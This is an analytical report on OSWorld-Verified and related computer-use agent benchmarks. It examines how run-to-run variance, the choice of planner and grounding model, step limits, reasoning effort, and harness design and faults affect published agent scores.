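Most OSWorld-Verified results contain no information about run-to-run variation. In the August 2026 copy published by Yutori, 94 of the 110 entries are based on a single run, and the table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for each. This 0.0 means that nobody measured the variation, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agent gets the same score every time.

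Each of the top seven scores comes from a single run. The highest entry with more than one run is Holo3-35B-A3B, in eighth place, with two. Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 (83.6%), Claude Opus 5 (83.4%) and Coasty CUA v1 (82.8%) are third, fourth and fifth. If each score has a run-to-run standard deviation of just 1 point, the difference between any two has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so another run could easily change their order. The 4.2-point gap between first and second place is less likely to be due to chance.

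Cost is one reason to run an agent only once. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues paid an average of $0.72 per task for Agent S3 with GPT-5, which comes to about $260 for one run of 361 tasks and $2,600 for ten. Longer tasks cost much more. On a selection of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues paid $7.39 per task for GPT-6 Astra at high effort. At that rate, one run of all 108 tasks would cost about $800.

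### Repeating the training as well

The runs described so far reuse a finished model, so they don't show how much a result depends on chance in training. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, also repeated the training. They used Holo3-35B-A3B on copies of five websites, with a frozen clock and the same starting state for every attempt. They trained the model to correct particular mistakes and then tested whether it chose the right action on saved screens.

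Results stayed the same when researchers retested the same trained model, but varied widely when they repeated the training. In one case, they trained a model to click a filter on a copy of the job site Indeed. The models from five separate training runs chose the correct click on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. In an earlier draft, the researchers had concluded from a score of 0 out of 14 that training could not correct the model's mistake on this task, but they withdrew the claim after these repeats.

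The stable results apply only to single actions on saved screens, so they don't show that whole tasks are equally repeatable. In one test of whole tasks, Sahu and Pandey got five successes out of five and then none out of five with the same configuration. They traced the difference to a server that reloaded the model before each attempt. Results became stable once they kept the model loaded.

A laboratory that reruns an agent with published weights doesn't have to worry about variation between training runs. That variation matters for the claim that a new training method produces better agents, because one successful training run may have been lucky.

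### What all the runs have in common

A standard deviation measures only the variation between runs, so it does not reveal a harness bug or an overloaded server that lowers every score by the same amount. Ten runs in one week also don't show how scores would change if the owner of a closed planner changed the model a month later.

The three strongest agents in the 2026 paper by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who ran each three times, also have leaderboard results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in its single leaderboard run and averaged 70.2% in the paper, a difference that chance could explain. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten leaderboard runs but 57.6% in the paper. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the standard error of that 5-point difference is about 1 point, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% on the leaderboard and 50.8% in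 the paper.

Some of these gaps may exist because the paper counted only full successes, while leaderboard scores can include partial credit. Differences in the harness, the step limit, the machines or the hosted model could also have contributed. More runs under either setup would make its average more precise but would not identify the cause of the difference.

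## What changes when the closed planner model is swapped

To find out why two scores differ, a laboratory has to change only one part of the agent. The planner is often the easiest part to change, since the harness may need only a new model name and an adjusted prompt. But developers often adopt a newer planner when they publish a new framework (the harness and any helper models around the planner). If the score rises, readers may credit the framework with a gain that came from the planner.

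GTA1, the two-part agent described earlier, is the most useful published case. Its developers ran all four combinations of two closed planners and two grounding models.

### How GTA1 chooses an action

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to enlarge every italic word in a document from 12 to 14 points. The harness collects eight proposals from the planner for the next action. One is to click the "Format..." button in the Find and Replace dialog, another to look for a settings button, and a third to press Ctrl+H.

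A judge model then receives the proposals, the current screenshot and the history, and returns the number of the best proposal. Its prompt lists criteria such as whether the action advances the goal and is possible on the current screen. The prompt also warns against choosing a proposal just because several others resemble it. In the example, the judge picks the "Format..." button, and the grounding model locates it.

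The agent does nothing on the desktop until the judge has chosen, so it can compare alternatives without undoing any of them. The planner produces the eight proposals at the same time, which limits the delay. But in these runs o3 or GPT-5 served as both planner and judge, so each step depends on nine outputs from closed models instead of one.

Sampling eight proposals doesn't help when all of them are wrong. In one failure, a user asked for 50 search results per page, which was impossible, and the planner kept proposing ways to find the setting. In another, the planner did not know how to add a note to a slide. A more accurate grounding model would not have prevented either failure.

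GTA1 trained its grounding models with reinforcement learning. Older methods trained a model to predict the exact centre of the target, although a click anywhere inside it would work. In GTA1, the model instead made eight attempts at each training example. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the point fell inside the target's box and 0 otherwise, and training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The smaller model started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the larger one from OpenCUA-32B, so the two differ in origin as well as size.

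### Two planners and two grounding models

The table shows the share of tasks that GTA1 completed within 100 steps. WindowsAgentArena is a similar benchmark that uses Windows instead of Linux.

| Planner and judge | Grounding model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 7 billion parameters | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 32 billion parameters | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7 billion parameters | 61.0% | 49.2% |
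| GPT-5 | 32 billion parameters | 63.4% | 50.6% |

On OSWorld-Verified, swapping the planner changed the score more than three times as much as swapping the grounding model. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added 7.9 points with the smaller grounding model and 8.0 with the larger one. Switching to the larger grounding model added 2.3 points with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5.

The leaderboard copied by Yutori has only the first and last of these combinations, listed as "GTA1 w/ o3" at 53.1% and "GTA1 w/ GPT-5" at 63.4%. About 2.3 points of the 10.3-point gap came from the larger grounding model, but the labels don't show the change in size, so a reader would naturally attribute the whole gap to the planner.

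The leaderboard records one run for each of its two entries, and the paper gives no standard deviations for any of the four combinations. If every combination has the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points measured for Agent S3 with GPT-5, the average planner effect of about 8 points has a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 10.9, so it is clearly more than chance. Under the same assumption, the average grounding effect of 2.35 points has an interval of −0.6 to 5.3, so it might be due to chance.

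GPT-5's large advantage over o3 on OSWorld-Verified did not carry over to the Windows benchmark. GPT-5 scored 1.3 points higher than o3 with the smaller grounding model and 0.6 points lower with the larger one, so the planner made almost no difference on average. The larger grounding model again added an average of 2.35 points.

The prompts are one possible explanation, because GTA1's developers wrote separate ones for o3 and GPT-5. The GPT-5 prompt requires the planner to start by writing a checklist of three to seven items and confirming that the task is feasible. It also requires the planner to edit LibreOffice spreadsheets through a function that sets cell values directly. The o3 prompt offers the same function but doesn't require it, and mentions impossible tasks only briefly. OSWorld has many spreadsheet tasks and 30 tasks that the agent should declare impossible, so the GPT-5 prompt's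 instructions could raise scores by several points there and by much less on Windows. The judge and its prompt changed too, so the 8-point effect combines changes to the planner, judge and prompts. The experiment cannot show how much of it GPT-5 would have produced with o3's prompts.

The smaller grounding model may have changed as well. GTA1's code page lists a July 2025 version and an October version that is about 5 points more accurate on two of three grounding tests. The 53.1% score with o3 dates from July, so the 61.0% score with GPT-5 may come from using a better grounding model with the same number of parameters.

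GTA1's developers measured the effect of sampling only on the original OSWorld, with o3 and the smaller grounding model. With a limit of 100 steps, sampling eight proposals per step scored 45.2%, compared with 43.4% for one. With a limit of 50 steps, the scores were 43.4% and 41.3%. "Test-time scaling", the feature named in the paper's title, therefore added about 2 points, a quarter of what the newer planner package added. Taken separately, either gain could be due to chance.

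### The same swap in other agents

Several other developers have published results for one framework with different planners. All the scores below are for OSWorld-Verified. The limit was 50 steps for UiPath's agent and 100 for the others.

| Agent | Planner swap | Scores | Gap in points | Dates on the leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA1, larger grounding model | o3 to GPT-5 | 55.4% to 63.4% | 8.0 | Only GPT-5 listed, October 2025 |
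| Agent S2.5 | o3 to GPT-5 | 56.0% to 58.4% | 2.4 | Only o3 listed, July 2025 |
| Agent S3 | o3 to GPT-5 | 61.1% to 62.6% | 1.5 | Only GPT-5 listed, October 2025 |
| Agent S3 | GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 | 49.8% to 62.6% | 12.8 | Only GPT-5 listed, October 2025 |
| Agent S3 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.6% to 66.0% | 3.4 | October and December 2025 |
| UiPath Screen Agent | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.6% to 64.4% | 10.8 | September and December 2025 |
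| Pointer Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 81.5% to 83.6% | 2.1 | Both 21 May 2026 |

The score gap between two planners can be large in one framework and small in another. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised the score by 8 points in GTA1 but only 1.5 in Agent S3, according to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025). Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by 10.8 points in UiPath's agent and 3.4 in Agent S3. A laboratory therefore can't subtract the planner effect measured in one framework from a score obtained in another.

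Agent S3 may get more out of a weaker planner, for example because it can solve parts of a task by writing code. UiPath's leaderboard entries have no coding actions, but GTA1's do, so coding actions cannot be the whole explanation.

UiPath's developers may also have improved their software between September and December. The leaderboard lists the planner for each entry but not the harness version, and prompts, error handling and helper models could have changed in three months. The Pointer pair controls for this better because both entries have the same date.

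Its gap is small, however. If each run had Agent S3's standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps above roughly 4 points. The Pointer and Agent S2.5 gaps are well below that, and UiPath's is far above it.

The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in Agent S3 has the best statistical support, with ten runs for GPT-5 and five for Opus. The 3.4-point gap has a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 4.9 points. This interval does not account for code changes in the two months between the entries.

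XLANG Lab verifies all the leaderboard entries by running the submitted agents itself and requiring the developers to disclose their implementations. This makes the machines and tasks more alike than they are across separate papers, but websites and closed models could still change between July and December. Two of the four GTA1 combinations, o3 with the larger grounding model and GPT-5 with the smaller one, appear only in the paper.

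### Planner and grounding model compared

The choice of grounding model made a small difference in GTA1 because both models were already good. The effect is much larger when the alternative is no grounding model. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, trained grounding models called Jedi on 4 million synthetic examples. They paired these with a general-purpose planner in a simple harness so that a complex framework would not obscure the result.

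| | Planner alone | With Jedi-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 27.0% |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

Without a separate grounding model, a planner has to write the screen coordinates itself, which neither GPT-4o nor o3 did well. Adding the grounding model Jedi raised the score by 22 points with GPT-4o and by 28 with o3. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised the score by 18 points without Jedi and by 24 with Jedi. In this comparison, adding the grounding model had a slightly larger effect than changing the planner.

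The two improvements also reinforce each other, because the agent usually needs both a correct plan and accurate clicks to complete a task. The credit each one receives therefore depends on which change is made first. The full rise from GPT-4o alone to o3 with Jedi is 46 points. If the planner changes first, it accounts for 18 points and Jedi for 28. If Jedi is added first, it accounts for 22 and the planner for 24. Averaging the two orders, which is a convention and not a measurement, gives 21 points to the planner and 25 to Jedi.

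The paper's headline result depends heavily on the choice of planner. The preprint's abstract reports an improvement "from 5% to 27%" with GPT-4o as the planner. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Xie and colleagues (2025) report an improvement "from 23% to 51%" with o3. Between the two versions, the final score nearly doubled and the gain grew by 6 percentage points, without requiring a better grounding model.

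The Jedi result with GPT-4o is an average of four runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It is also harder to compare with the o3 result because the GTA1 paper lists it under the original OSWorld and the o3 result under OSWorld-Verified. Agents with scores on both versions show how much the revision might matter. GTA1 with o3 scored 7.9 points higher on OSWorld-Verified, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.4 points higher, and UI-TARS-1.5 scored 0.7 points lower. If the revision accounts for as much as 8 of the 24 points between GPT-4o and o3 with Jedi, the planner still accounts for about 16.

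Improving grounding brings quickly diminishing returns. On OSWorld-G, a set of 564 grounding questions based on OSWorld screenshots, Jedi-7B found the target 63.8% of the time when the instructions spelled out what to look for. GTA1's two models found it 67.7% and 72.2% of the time. With o3 as the planner, agents using these models completed 51.0%, 53.1% and 55.4% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, respectively. Adding Jedi-7B raised o3's score by 28 points, but the next 8 points of grounding accuracy came with only about 4 more, some of which probably came from GTA1's sampling.

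Training can also teach a planner to click without a separate grounding model. On the original OSWorld, o3 alone scored 20.1%, while OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which is based on o3 and trained for computer use, scored 42.9%. GTA1, using ordinary o3 and a separate grounding model, scored 45.2%. Computer-use training thus closed about nine tenths of the gap between o3 alone and GTA1, although OpenAI's agent had up to 200 steps and GTA1 only 100.

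### How much of a gain belongs to the planner

Write S(f, p) for the score of framework f with planner p. A new framework f₂ often arrives with a new planner p₂, and its developers compare it with an old framework f₁ that used an old planner p₁. The gain they report has two parts:

S(f₂, p₂) − S(f₁, p₁) = [S(f₂, p₂) − S(f₂, p₁)] + [S(f₂, p₁) − S(f₁, p₁)]

The first bracket is the planner's contribution and the second is the framework's. Separating them requires one more result, from running the new framework with the old planner. The GTA1 paper includes this result, so both contributions can be calculated for that agent.

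GTA1 scored 63.4% with GPT-5 and 55.4% with o3, while Jedi scored 51.0% with o3. Changing the planner from o3 to GPT-5 therefore accounts for 8.0 points, or 65%, of the 12.4-point gain over Jedi with o3, and changing the framework accounts for the other 4.4. Sampling eight proposals may account for about 2 of those 4.4 points, if it helped as much as it did on the original OSWorld. The better grounding model, other harness differences, and chance would account for the rest. Each o3 score comes from a single run, so the 95% interval for the framework's contribution runs from about 0.2 to 8.6 points.

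The split could come out differently in the other order, which would require a score for Jedi with GPT-5. The leaderboard has none.

When a paper leaves out the additional result, results from other frameworks can give only a rough range for the planner's contribution. For example, a team in late 2025 might have moved from o3 to GPT-5 and reported an 8-point gain for its new framework. The same planner swap added 1.5 points in Agent S3 and 8.0 in GTA1, so the planner could be responsible for anywhere from a fifth of the gain to all of it.

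The choice of planner can also change which framework appears better. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes an agent in which an orchestrator model divides up the task and hands each part to either a programmer, which writes code, or an operator, which uses the mouse and keyboard. The agent scored 59.9% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps. GTA1 scored 3.5 points higher than CoAct-1 when its planner was GPT-5, but 4.5 points lower when its planner was o3.

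*CoAct-1* combined o3 with two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and a version of the Computer-Using Agent, so even this comparison isn't between two agents with the same planner. Another laboratory trying to reproduce the result needs the name, snapshot, and role of every model, because a change to any of the three could change the score.

The choice of framework may also have a large effect on scores. With GPT-5 as the planner and a limit of 50 steps, UiPath's agent scored 53.6% and OS-Symphony, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 65.8%. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 steps, four frameworks ranged from 66.0% for Agent S3 to 76.3% for VLAA-GUI. These gaps of 10 to 12 points are as large as most of the planner effects in the table above, but the frameworks also differ in their helper models, permitted actions and dates.

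### Which planner should a framework use in its evaluation?

Developers can reasonably reply that a framework should be judged with the best planner available, since people use the whole agent and nobody choosing one today would want it paired with o3. An old planner may also put a new framework at an unfair disadvantage. GTA1's developers needed different prompts for o3 and GPT-5, so a framework built around GPT-5 might perform badly with o3 for reasons that wouldn't matter in practice.

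There is also a scientific argument for testing with the best planner, because some components make up for weaknesses that later models don't have. A separate grounding model more than doubled o3's score, but it would add much less to a planner that already clicks accurately. A framework tested with an old planner could therefore appear to offer a benefit that it no longer provides with newer ones.

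These arguments are sound if the question is which agent works best, but testing whether a new method improves on an old one requires both to use the same planner. The best planner keeps changing. Leading frameworks on the leaderboard used o3 in July 2025, GPT-5 in October, Claude Opus 4.5 in December and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. If every team uses the best planner available at the time, two papers published half a year apart will almost never share one. A later team can't always make the comparison by rerunning the old agent, because the provider may have withdrawn that agent's planner.

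Reporting an additional result with an open-weight planner, whose weights anyone can download, would solve part of this problem. Another laboratory could load the same weights years later and run the old and new frameworks side by side. It could also control the serving software and repeat the runs without depending on a company's prices or usage limits.

The weakness of this approach is that a method may help a small open model much more than a strong closed one. GTA1 reports that its sampling method, with 32 proposals per step, let the open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B do better in 15 steps than it did in 100 steps without the method. For o3, eight proposals per step raised the score by only about 2 points. The comparison is inexact because the numbers of proposals differ, but it shows why an open-weight result should accompany the result with the best planner, not replace it.

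Open models have also become much stronger. Holo3-35B-A3B, the downloadable model that Sahu and Pandey retrained, averaged 80.4% over two runs on OSWorld-Verified, only 3.2 points below the better of the two Pointer Agent entries. Holo3 ran as a complete agent, so it might do better or worse as the planner inside another framework. Still, a team that wants a repeatable planner can now use an open model that completes most of the tasks.

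### Single models and frameworks in 2026

When XLANG Lab launched OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, frameworks clearly outscored single models. The best framework, CoAct-1, scored 60.8% with 150 steps, while the best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 43.9%. XLANG Lab concluded that "sophisticated orchestration layers can dramatically amplify the capabilities of reasoning models".

Most of that lead disappeared within months. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% without a framework, almost exactly what Agent S3 and GTA1 scored with GPT-5. In the leaderboard copy of 7 August 2026, the framework Intelligence-Indeed Agent is first with 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5, without a framework, is second with 86.0%. By then, the gap between the best framework and the best single model had shrunk from 17 points to 4. Five of the top ten entries are frameworks, and the leaderboard classifies the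 other five as models.

The remaining gap is hard to interpret. The leaderboard does not name the planner in Intelligence-Indeed Agent, so readers can't compare the agent with its planner working alone. The agent can also use coding actions, which the Claude Fable 5 entry cannot, and this may account for some of the agent's 4-point lead. Each score also comes from a single run.

Pointer Agent allows a more direct estimate because one of its planners also has its own entry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone in March 2026 and 81.5% inside Pointer's framework in May, a gain of 9.4 points. In 2025, Agent S3 had raised o3's score by 38 points, from 23.0% to 61.1%. A stronger model leaves less room for improvement, so the share of failures removed is a fairer measure than points gained. Agent S3 removed about 49% of o3's failures, and Pointer's framework removed about 34% of Sonnet's. By this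 measure, the benefit of a framework had fallen by less than a third. However, Pointer's entry, like Agent S3's, had coding actions that the model alone did not.

A new model can now provide a similar improvement without any framework. Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% in January 2026, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 73.1% in April. In a native agent like this, one model does both the planning and the grounding, so replacing it changes both at once and makes a two-by-two test like GTA1's impossible.

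## How step limits, reasoning effort and the agent's software shift the score

Two laboratories can use the same snapshot of the same planner and get scores that differ more than they did in most of the planner swaps above. The planner's name doesn't specify how many steps the agent may take, how long the model reasons, what it can see and do, or how accurately the harness carries out its commands. Several experiments have kept the model fixed and changed one of these factors.

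### The step limit

XLANG Lab tested several agents at more than one step limit. The percentage scores below come from Yutori's published copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
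| OpenCUA-72B preview | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Jedi-7B with o3 | 42.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| CoAct-1 | 39.8 | 56.4 | 59.9 |

Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 let o3 complete two and a half times as many tasks. When o3 used Jedi to find its targets, the same increase raised the score by only a fifth. This is probably because o3 alone often misses its targets and needs several tries.

The step limit can also reverse a ranking. Jedi with o3 leads CoAct-1 by 2.6 points at 15 steps but trails it by 8.9 points at 100 steps.

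Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap could easily be chance if the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, as it is for Agent S3 with GPT-5. But a longer limit can lower the score, because an agent that has finished the task without realising it may keep going and undo its work. OpenCUA-7B fell from 28.2% at 50 steps to 26.6% at 100, with three runs at each limit. Given the combined standard deviation of 0.9 points for the OpenCUA models, that drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

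Agents often waste extra steps. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) examined GTA1 on 39 tasks and found that in 23% of its failures, the planner kept choosing the right action while the grounding model kept returning the wrong coordinates. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 used all 100 steps, 72 of them in loops. It escaped such loops about half the time, so some of the extra steps helped.

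The same limit also affects some models much more than others. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with CUA Driver, an open-source set of tools for operating a desktop. Under a 100-step limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of steps on 148 of 361 tasks, GPT-5.4 on about 29, Grok 4.7 on 27 and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. A higher limit could therefore raise Gemini's score a great deal while hardly changing Claude's.

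### What counts as a step

Suppose an agent clicks a text field, types a name and presses Enter. This takes three steps if the harness sends one action at a time, but only one if it lets the model send several actions together.

Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the shortest sequence a person would need for every OSWorld task, counted both in single actions and in groups of actions that need no new screenshot in between. Tasks in LibreOffice Calc, the spreadsheet program, take an average of 13.2 actions, or 4.5 groups. With a 15-step limit, an agent that sends single actions has to be almost as efficient as a person on these tasks, while one that sends groups can use three times as many steps as a person.

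Published definitions of a step differ. Aggarwal and colleagues count each request that contains desktop actions as one step, regardless of the number of actions. Wang and colleagues count each response from the model, which may include several such requests. At its highest reasoning effort, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 26 responses, 70 requests and 146 individual actions per OSWorld task. A limit of 100 steps would leave plenty of room if steps were counted as responses or requests, but would stop the average task early if they were counted as individual actions.

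Some steps in Agent S3 contain even more work because the planner can hand part of a task to a coding agent, which may write and run code several times before it returns control.

When the step limit is high enough, sending one action at a time slows an agent down but doesn't necessarily lower its score. Aggarwal and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, to look at a new screenshot after every action. It scored 91.6% on their 50 OSWorld tasks both with and without this restriction, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. The limit was 500 steps, and the restricted agent needed only 16.5 per task.

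Longer tasks leave less room under a step limit. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra at the same effort averaged 53 requests and 194 actions per task. *OSWorld 2.0* reports results for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Astra's average task would fit within the 150-step limit if each request counted as a step, but not if each action did.

### Reasoning effort

Aggarwal and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort while keeping the model and harness the same. They used 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0. Their scores, shown here in percent, include partial credit.

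| Model | Benchmark | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | OSWorld | 33.6 | 57.6 | 59.6 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OSWorld | 91.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OSWorld 2.0 | 35.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld | 90.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | OSWorld | 67.6 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
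| Muse Spark 1.3 | OSWorld 2.0 | 33.7 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 32.2 |

Going from low to medium effort raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score by 24 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 in Agent S3. It also cut the average time per task from 492 seconds to 268. At low effort, the model wrote fewer than half as many tokens but needed 56 calls per task instead of 33, because it kept repeating actions that didn't work. In some spreadsheet tasks, for example, it repeatedly tried to enter text with key combinations instead of typing it. High effort added another 2 points, but that is only one task out of 50 and could be chance.

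At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash already matched the highest OSWorld score of any configuration, and more reasoning did not improve its score. On OSWorld 2.0, medium effort added 24.6 points. A laboratory that chose the setting from the OSWorld results would pick low effort, which is also the cheapest, and would badly underestimate the model on OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks.

Raising Muse Spark 1.3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its score by about 10 points on OSWorld but barely changed it on OSWorld 2.0, even though the tasks there are harder. The best setting has to be found separately for each model and benchmark.

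Each company defines its own reasoning effort levels, so setting every model to "low" does not make a comparison equal. At low effort on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra generated about 10,000 tokens per task, Gemini 3.8 Flash 20,000, Claude Opus 5 31,000 and Claude Sonnet 5 57,000. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard has a column for the step limit but none for reasoning effort.

### The same model in two harnesses

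GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, attempted the same 50 OSWorld tasks in two harnesses. The first was a simple loop that called the model's API directly, and the second was Codex, which keeps its own history and provides screenshots when the model requests them.

| Reasoning effort | Direct API | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 61.8%, 74 seconds per task | 75.6%, 145 seconds |
| Medium | 75.6%, 119 seconds | 67.6%, 189 seconds |
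| High | 81.6%, 161 seconds | 79.6%, 325 seconds |

Codex was 13.8 points better at low effort and 8 points worse at medium. Each score comes from a single run on a small set of tasks. If Luna's results were as unstable as Agent S3's with GPT-5, the score from one run on these tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the difference between two runs would have one of about 5.7. The gap at low effort would then be hard to attribute to chance, but chance could plausibly explain the gaps at medium and high effort. The gap changed by 21.8 points between low and medium effort, which would be about 2.7 standard deviations, so which harness is better probably depends on the effort level.

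Removing part of a harness can help as much as adding something. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) removed the manager from Agent S2, a model that divided each task into subgoals for a worker. With GPT-5, the share of OSWorld tasks completed rose from 48.8% to 57.9%, and the average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 19. They argue that recent models can follow a short plan without a manager, whose subgoals may go out of date as the screen changes.

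A harness can also change after publication. Wang and colleagues revised their software after their main experiments, and the released version scored 70.1% with GPT-5.4, while the earlier version scored 65.8% on the same 360 tasks. Three runs of the earlier version differed by only about 1.2 points. A laboratory that installed the release would therefore probably get a higher score than the paper's main result.

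### When the harness carries out the wrong action

A harness can mistranslate a correct reply from the model. To find such faults, Aggarwal and colleagues built CUA-AutoDebug, a test suite with a desktop application that records every input it receives. The model gets a short instruction, such as clicking a coloured square, and the researchers compare its reply, the action the harness executed and the input that reached the application. The error is the model's if the reply was wrong, and the harness's if the reply was right but the executed action was not.

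They found the following faults in harnesses for Gemini and Qwen3.5.

| Harness | What the model requested | What the harness did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Scroll down five clicks of the wheel | Scrolled up 600 |
| Gemini | Press F5 or Page Down | Typed the name of the key as text |
| Qwen3.5 | Middle-click the target | Nothing |
| Qwen3.5 | Click while holding Ctrl | Released Ctrl before clicking |
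| Qwen3.5 | Move the pointer, then scroll or drag | Only moved the pointer |

The scrolling fault occurred because the harness reversed the scroll direction and treated a distance in pixels as a number of wheel clicks. All six repetitions of the scroll test failed before the researchers corrected the code, and all six passed afterwards. The same test suite also revealed faults in how virtual machines handle input, which can affect any model that uses those machines.

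Aggarwal and colleagues don't report benchmark scores before and after these corrections, so the size of the effect on the score is unknown. Repeated runs would not reveal the problem, and on a leaderboard the lost points would look like a weakness of the model.

Faults that produce an error message may lower scores less than faults that don't, such as a reversed scroll. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the harness rejected 17.4% of GPT-5.4's desktop commands because their arguments were malformed. Adding written instructions on how to use the tools cut this to 1.4%, but the average score rose only from 64.0% to 65.6%. The model could usually detect that a command had failed and try again.

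### Code and the accessibility tree

Agents that can run code may be able to skip much of the clicking, for example by changing a whole spreadsheet column with one line of code. Agent S3, made by adding a coding agent to the version of Agent S2 without a manager, raised the score from 57.9% to 62.6%. If the lower score comes from one run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap is about three standard errors. Six of the top ten entries on the August 2026 leaderboard could use coding actions.

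Editing the same file through both code and the graphical interface can also cause conflicts. In some failed attempts, Agent S3's planner did not detect the coding agent's changes and overwrote them through the interface.

The accessibility tree has a less predictable effect. Abhyankar and colleagues gave it to Agent S2 along with screenshots, on one task per application. The image-editing task fell from 49 steps to 17, while the word-processor task rose from 21 and the spreadsheet task from 14 to the 50-step limit. Trees for office programs can contain thousands of elements, and the harness included the tree in every prompt. One task per application is too few for general conclusions, but the changes are large enough that whether an agent used the tree is an important part of its description.

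How the harness presents the tree matters too. The software built by Wang and colleagues, Hybrid Computer Use, shows the model a compact version and lets it act on elements by reference, without coordinates. After each action, it returns only what changed. They ran GPT-5.4 three times on 361 OSWorld tasks in each of several versions:

| Tools available | Mean score | Standard deviation, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
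| Code, accessibility, screenshots and mouse | 65.6% | 0.6 |
| Code, screenshots and mouse | 62.8% | 0.7 |
| Code and accessibility | 66.1% | 1.7 |

Removing the accessibility tools lowered the score by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.2. Removing the screenshot and mouse tools made no clear difference to the score, though the agent needed 12% more steps. An agent can therefore complete about two thirds of a benchmark designed around screenshots and mouse clicks without using either. Its score validly measures task completion but is weak evidence of how well the model reads a screen. All three versions could run code, so the experiment can't show how much of the score depended on running code.

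### Choosing among ten whole attempts

Agent S3's score with GPT-5 rose from 62.6% to 69.9% when a judge model chose among ten attempts. This judge compares complete attempts, each made on a separate copy of the machine, whereas GTA1's judge picks single actions.

Full records of ten attempts would be too long to compare directly. For each action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after it and describes what changed. If the action used the pointer, the model also gets a marker at the target and an enlarged view of the area, which helps it detect missed clicks. The judge reads the descriptions of all ten attempts, along with the first and last screenshots of each, and chooses one attempt.

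The judge has to compare attempts with one another to raise the score substantially. With GPT-5 Mini as the planner, the average attempt succeeded on 49.8% of tasks. A judge that rated each attempt separately raised this to only 50.4%, while one that compared attempts raised it to 60.2%. With ten attempts, the comparative judge's 10.4-point gain covered about four fifths of the 12.8-point gap between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 in a single attempt.

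The judge can help only when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, which happened on 159 tasks with GPT-5. On these, it chose a successful attempt 78.4% of the time according to OSWorld's evaluators. The researchers then checked by hand the choices that the evaluators had marked as failures, and raised the figure to 92.8% because some were valid solutions. They didn't recheck the choices marked as successes, so the check could only raise the figure.

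The leaderboard lists both scores under a limit of 100 steps. That limit applies to each attempt, so the agent with ten attempts could take up to 1,000 steps per task. The attempts alone cost about $7.20 per task, compared with $0.72 for a single attempt. A separate column marks the 69.9% entry as using several attempts, but a reader who compares only the model and the step limit would see two apparently identical setups with scores 7.3 points apart.

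### The best harness for each model, or one for all?

The main argument for running every model in the same harness is that differences in the software then cannot explain why one model scores higher. A shared harness also prevents a laboratory from spending far more time tuning the software around its own model than around a competitor's.

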